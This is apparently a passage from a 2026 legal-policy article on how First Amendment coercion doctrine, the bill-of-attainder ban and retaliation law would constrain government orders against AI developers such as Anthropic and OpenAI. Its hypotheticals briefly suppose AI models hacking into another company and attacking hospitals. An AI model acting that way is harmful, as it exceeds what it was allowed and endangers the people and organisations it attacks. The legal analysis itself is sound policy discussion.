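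Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not reach the speech claim. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves government contractors less certain about what can get them excluded. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thinks a rehearing is likely, pointing to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

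Even if Katsas's opinion stands, it would help a licensing agency less than it helps the Pentagon, because courts give the government more freedom when it decides what to buy than when it regulates private business. An agency could still refuse a license to a developer that rejected a lawful security condition, but not to one that had merely criticized it.

### When a request becomes a threat

Officials can also pressure a company without issuing an order, as they may have done when they asked OpenAI in June 2026 to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The leading case on this is *NRA v. Vullo* (Supreme Court, 2024). Maria Vullo was New York's chief financial regulator in 2018, when a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. According to the National Rifle Association (NRA), she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would go easier on unrelated violations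 if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups.

The Supreme Court unanimously let the NRA's lawsuit proceed. It said officials may criticize a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not threaten to use government power to punish or suppress its speech. Courts ask whether someone could reasonably understand the official's words, in context, as such a threat. They consider the official's tone and regulatory power, whether the listener felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences. Vullo could have penalized Lloyd's for real insurance violations, but she could not offer leniency in exchange for help silencing the NRA.

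*Kennedy v. Warren* (Ninth Circuit, 2023) shows that officials may still criticize a company in strong terms. Sen. Elizabeth Warren had written to Amazon objecting that its search results promoted a book containing COVID-19 misinformation. The court refused to order her to retract the letter because she had not threatened any penalty and, as a single senator, had no power to impose one.

The Commerce Secretary has much more power over an AI developer. Officials were persuading OpenAI if they showed it evidence that GPT-5.6 was unusually good at hacking and urged it to wait, but they were threatening it if they added that a refusal would bring an export order by evening. OpenAI may have understood that risk without an explicit threat, because Commerce forced two Anthropic models offline the same month. But a court would want some evidence linking the request to a penalty, because regulators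 could hardly ask for anything if their power alone made every request a threat.

Proof of a threat would not be enough, because *Vullo* concerns threats meant to punish or suppress speech. The government would say it wanted to keep a hacking tool away from criminals. OpenAI would have to show that releasing the model was protected speech, or that officials really objected to the content of its output. The company would have a much easier case if officials threatened it to change a chatbot's answers about immigration.

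Without a speech claim, OpenAI could argue that officials had no legal authority to demand the limit, but the officials could reply that they had demanded nothing. A developer that depends on the government's goodwill also has little reason to sue, and its customers would face the same problem of proof as the users who lost in *Murthy*. Even a plaintiff who proves coercion may not receive damages. In 2025, after the NRA's case returned to the Second Circuit, the court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

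Congress could make voluntary limits easier to judge by requiring officials to put each request in writing, give their reasons and state that the company may refuse without penalty. This would take only a few minutes in an emergency, and it would protect officials from later accusations that they threatened the company over the phone.

### Laws that punish a named company

The ban on bills of attainder applies to legislatures, so it would not cover a Commerce Department letter or a presidential order. In *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977), the Supreme Court described a bill of attainder as a law that determines guilt and punishes an identifiable person without the protections of a trial. Congress had taken control of Richard Nixon's presidential papers and tapes after he made an agreement that could have let him destroy the tapes. The law named him, but the Court upheld it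 7–2. It considered him "a legitimate class of one" because other recent presidents' papers were already in libraries, and found that Congress wanted to preserve the records, not punish him.

To decide whether a law is punishment, courts ask whether it resembles historical punishments such as imprisonment, confiscation or exclusion from a profession. They also ask whether its burdens reasonably serve another purpose and whether legislators meant to punish.

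Technology companies have usually lost when they challenged a law as a bill of attainder. In 2017 Congress barred federal agencies from using software made by Kaspersky, a Russian cybersecurity company. The D.C. Circuit rejected the company's challenge in *Kaspersky Lab v. Department of Homeland Security* (2018), finding that Congress was protecting government computers from Russian hackers. In *Huawei Technologies USA v. United States* (Eastern District of Texas, 2020), a judge upheld a law that kept federal agencies, and many companies they paid, from using equipment made by two Chinese companies, though Huawei could still sell to other customers. The D.C. Circuit also rejected an attainder claim in *TikTok v. Garland*, which involved a ban that TikTok could avoid by changing owners.

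A company won a bill of attainder challenge in *Consolidated Edison v. Pataki* (Second Circuit, 2002). After a leak shut down one of the utility's nuclear reactors, New York's legislature declared that the company had failed to take reasonable care and barred it from passing the cost on to customers. The court held that the law was a bill of attainder because the legislature had found the company guilty and punished it. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the ban on bills of attainder protects corporations, though the Second Circuit held that it does and the D.C. Circuit assumed so in *Kaspersky*.

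If Congress barred OpenAI, by name, from training new models because ChatGPT had broken into another AI company, the law would look much like New York's, because it would blame one company for a past event and penalize it. It would also be harsher than the laws in *Kaspersky* and *Huawei*, which restricted sales to the government and its contractors but not a company's basic business. Congress would have a better defense if it suspended training only until OpenAI passed a security review, since the company could then end the restriction by fixing the problem. But Congress would still have to explain why competitors with the same weaknesses could keep training.

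A compute threshold that only two or three companies meet is much safer than a law that names one company. A law is not a bill of attainder just because it affects few companies, and a threshold also applies to any company that crosses it later. In *Selective Service System v. Minnesota Public Interest Research Group* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld a law denying federal aid to male students who had not registered for the draft, partly because they could still register and qualify. Similarly, a developer could avoid a threshold by training a smaller model.

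Congress could still write neutral language that fits only one company, such as a ban on training by anyone whose model hacked another company in July 2026. *SeaRiver Maritime Financial Holdings v. Mineta* (Ninth Circuit, 2002) concerned a law that barred ships from Alaska's Prince William Sound if they had spilled more than a million gallons of oil after March 22, 1989. The *Exxon Valdez* had spilled its oil there two days later. The court recognized that Congress had aimed at that ship but upheld the law as a way to prevent another spill. A developer barred from training anywhere in the country would have a stronger claim that Congress was punishing it, because the *Exxon Valdez* could still work elsewhere.

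### Written criteria and emergency orders

The fixed criteria and written findings that limit favoritism in licensing would also reduce these risks. Suppose an agency may suspend any model that breaks into at least 10 of 20 test networks. Two developers' models each break into 12, but the agency suspends only the one whose developer has criticized the president. The agency might have a good explanation, such as that the other developer had already restricted access. If it recorded that explanation when it made the decision, a court could check it. If it offered the explanation only after the suspended model's developer sued, a judge would have reason to suspect retaliation, as Lin did when the Pentagon changed its account of the risk.

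A court can uphold an order that has a sound basis even if officials made hostile remarks about the company. In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), an Ohio school board refused to rehire a teacher, partly because he had told a radio station about a new dress code for teachers. He had also made obscene gestures at students. The Supreme Court held that the board should have a chance to prove that it would have let him go anyway. An AI agency could likewise defend a suspension with test results and evidence that it had treated similar models the same way.

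However, even a weak retaliation suit could delay an order that people urgently need. Every major developer comments on AI policy, so almost any could claim that officials were punishing its views. If a developer's model were attacking hospitals, a judge who blocked a shutdown order while investigating officials' motives could put lives at risk. Just Security argues that courts should defer to the executive branch's real operational judgments but not to pretexts. The distinction is sensible, but a judge may not be able to tell a real judgment from a pretext in the first days of a crisis.

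In Anthropic's case, Lin's injunction came 27 days after the first announcements, so an order needed for only two weeks would have expired by then, but a court could block a 90-day order well before it expired. Congress could let emergency orders take effect immediately, send challenges to one court on a short schedule, and require the government to submit its evidence within a few days. A developer might then be offline for a week or two because of an order that turned out to be retaliatory, but officials could stop an attack without waiting for a lawsuit to end.

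Courts could also borrow a rule from retaliatory arrest cases. In *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019), the Supreme Court held that people who claim police arrested them for their speech generally lose if officers had probable cause. A similar rule for AI would defeat most retaliation claims if the agency had good evidence that a model was dangerous. But an agency with broad enough criteria could find something wrong with any critic's model. *Nieves* made an exception for people who can show that police usually do not arrest others for the same conduct. If courts kept that exception, a suspended developer could still win by showing that the agency had ignored an equally dangerous model from a company that had not criticized it.
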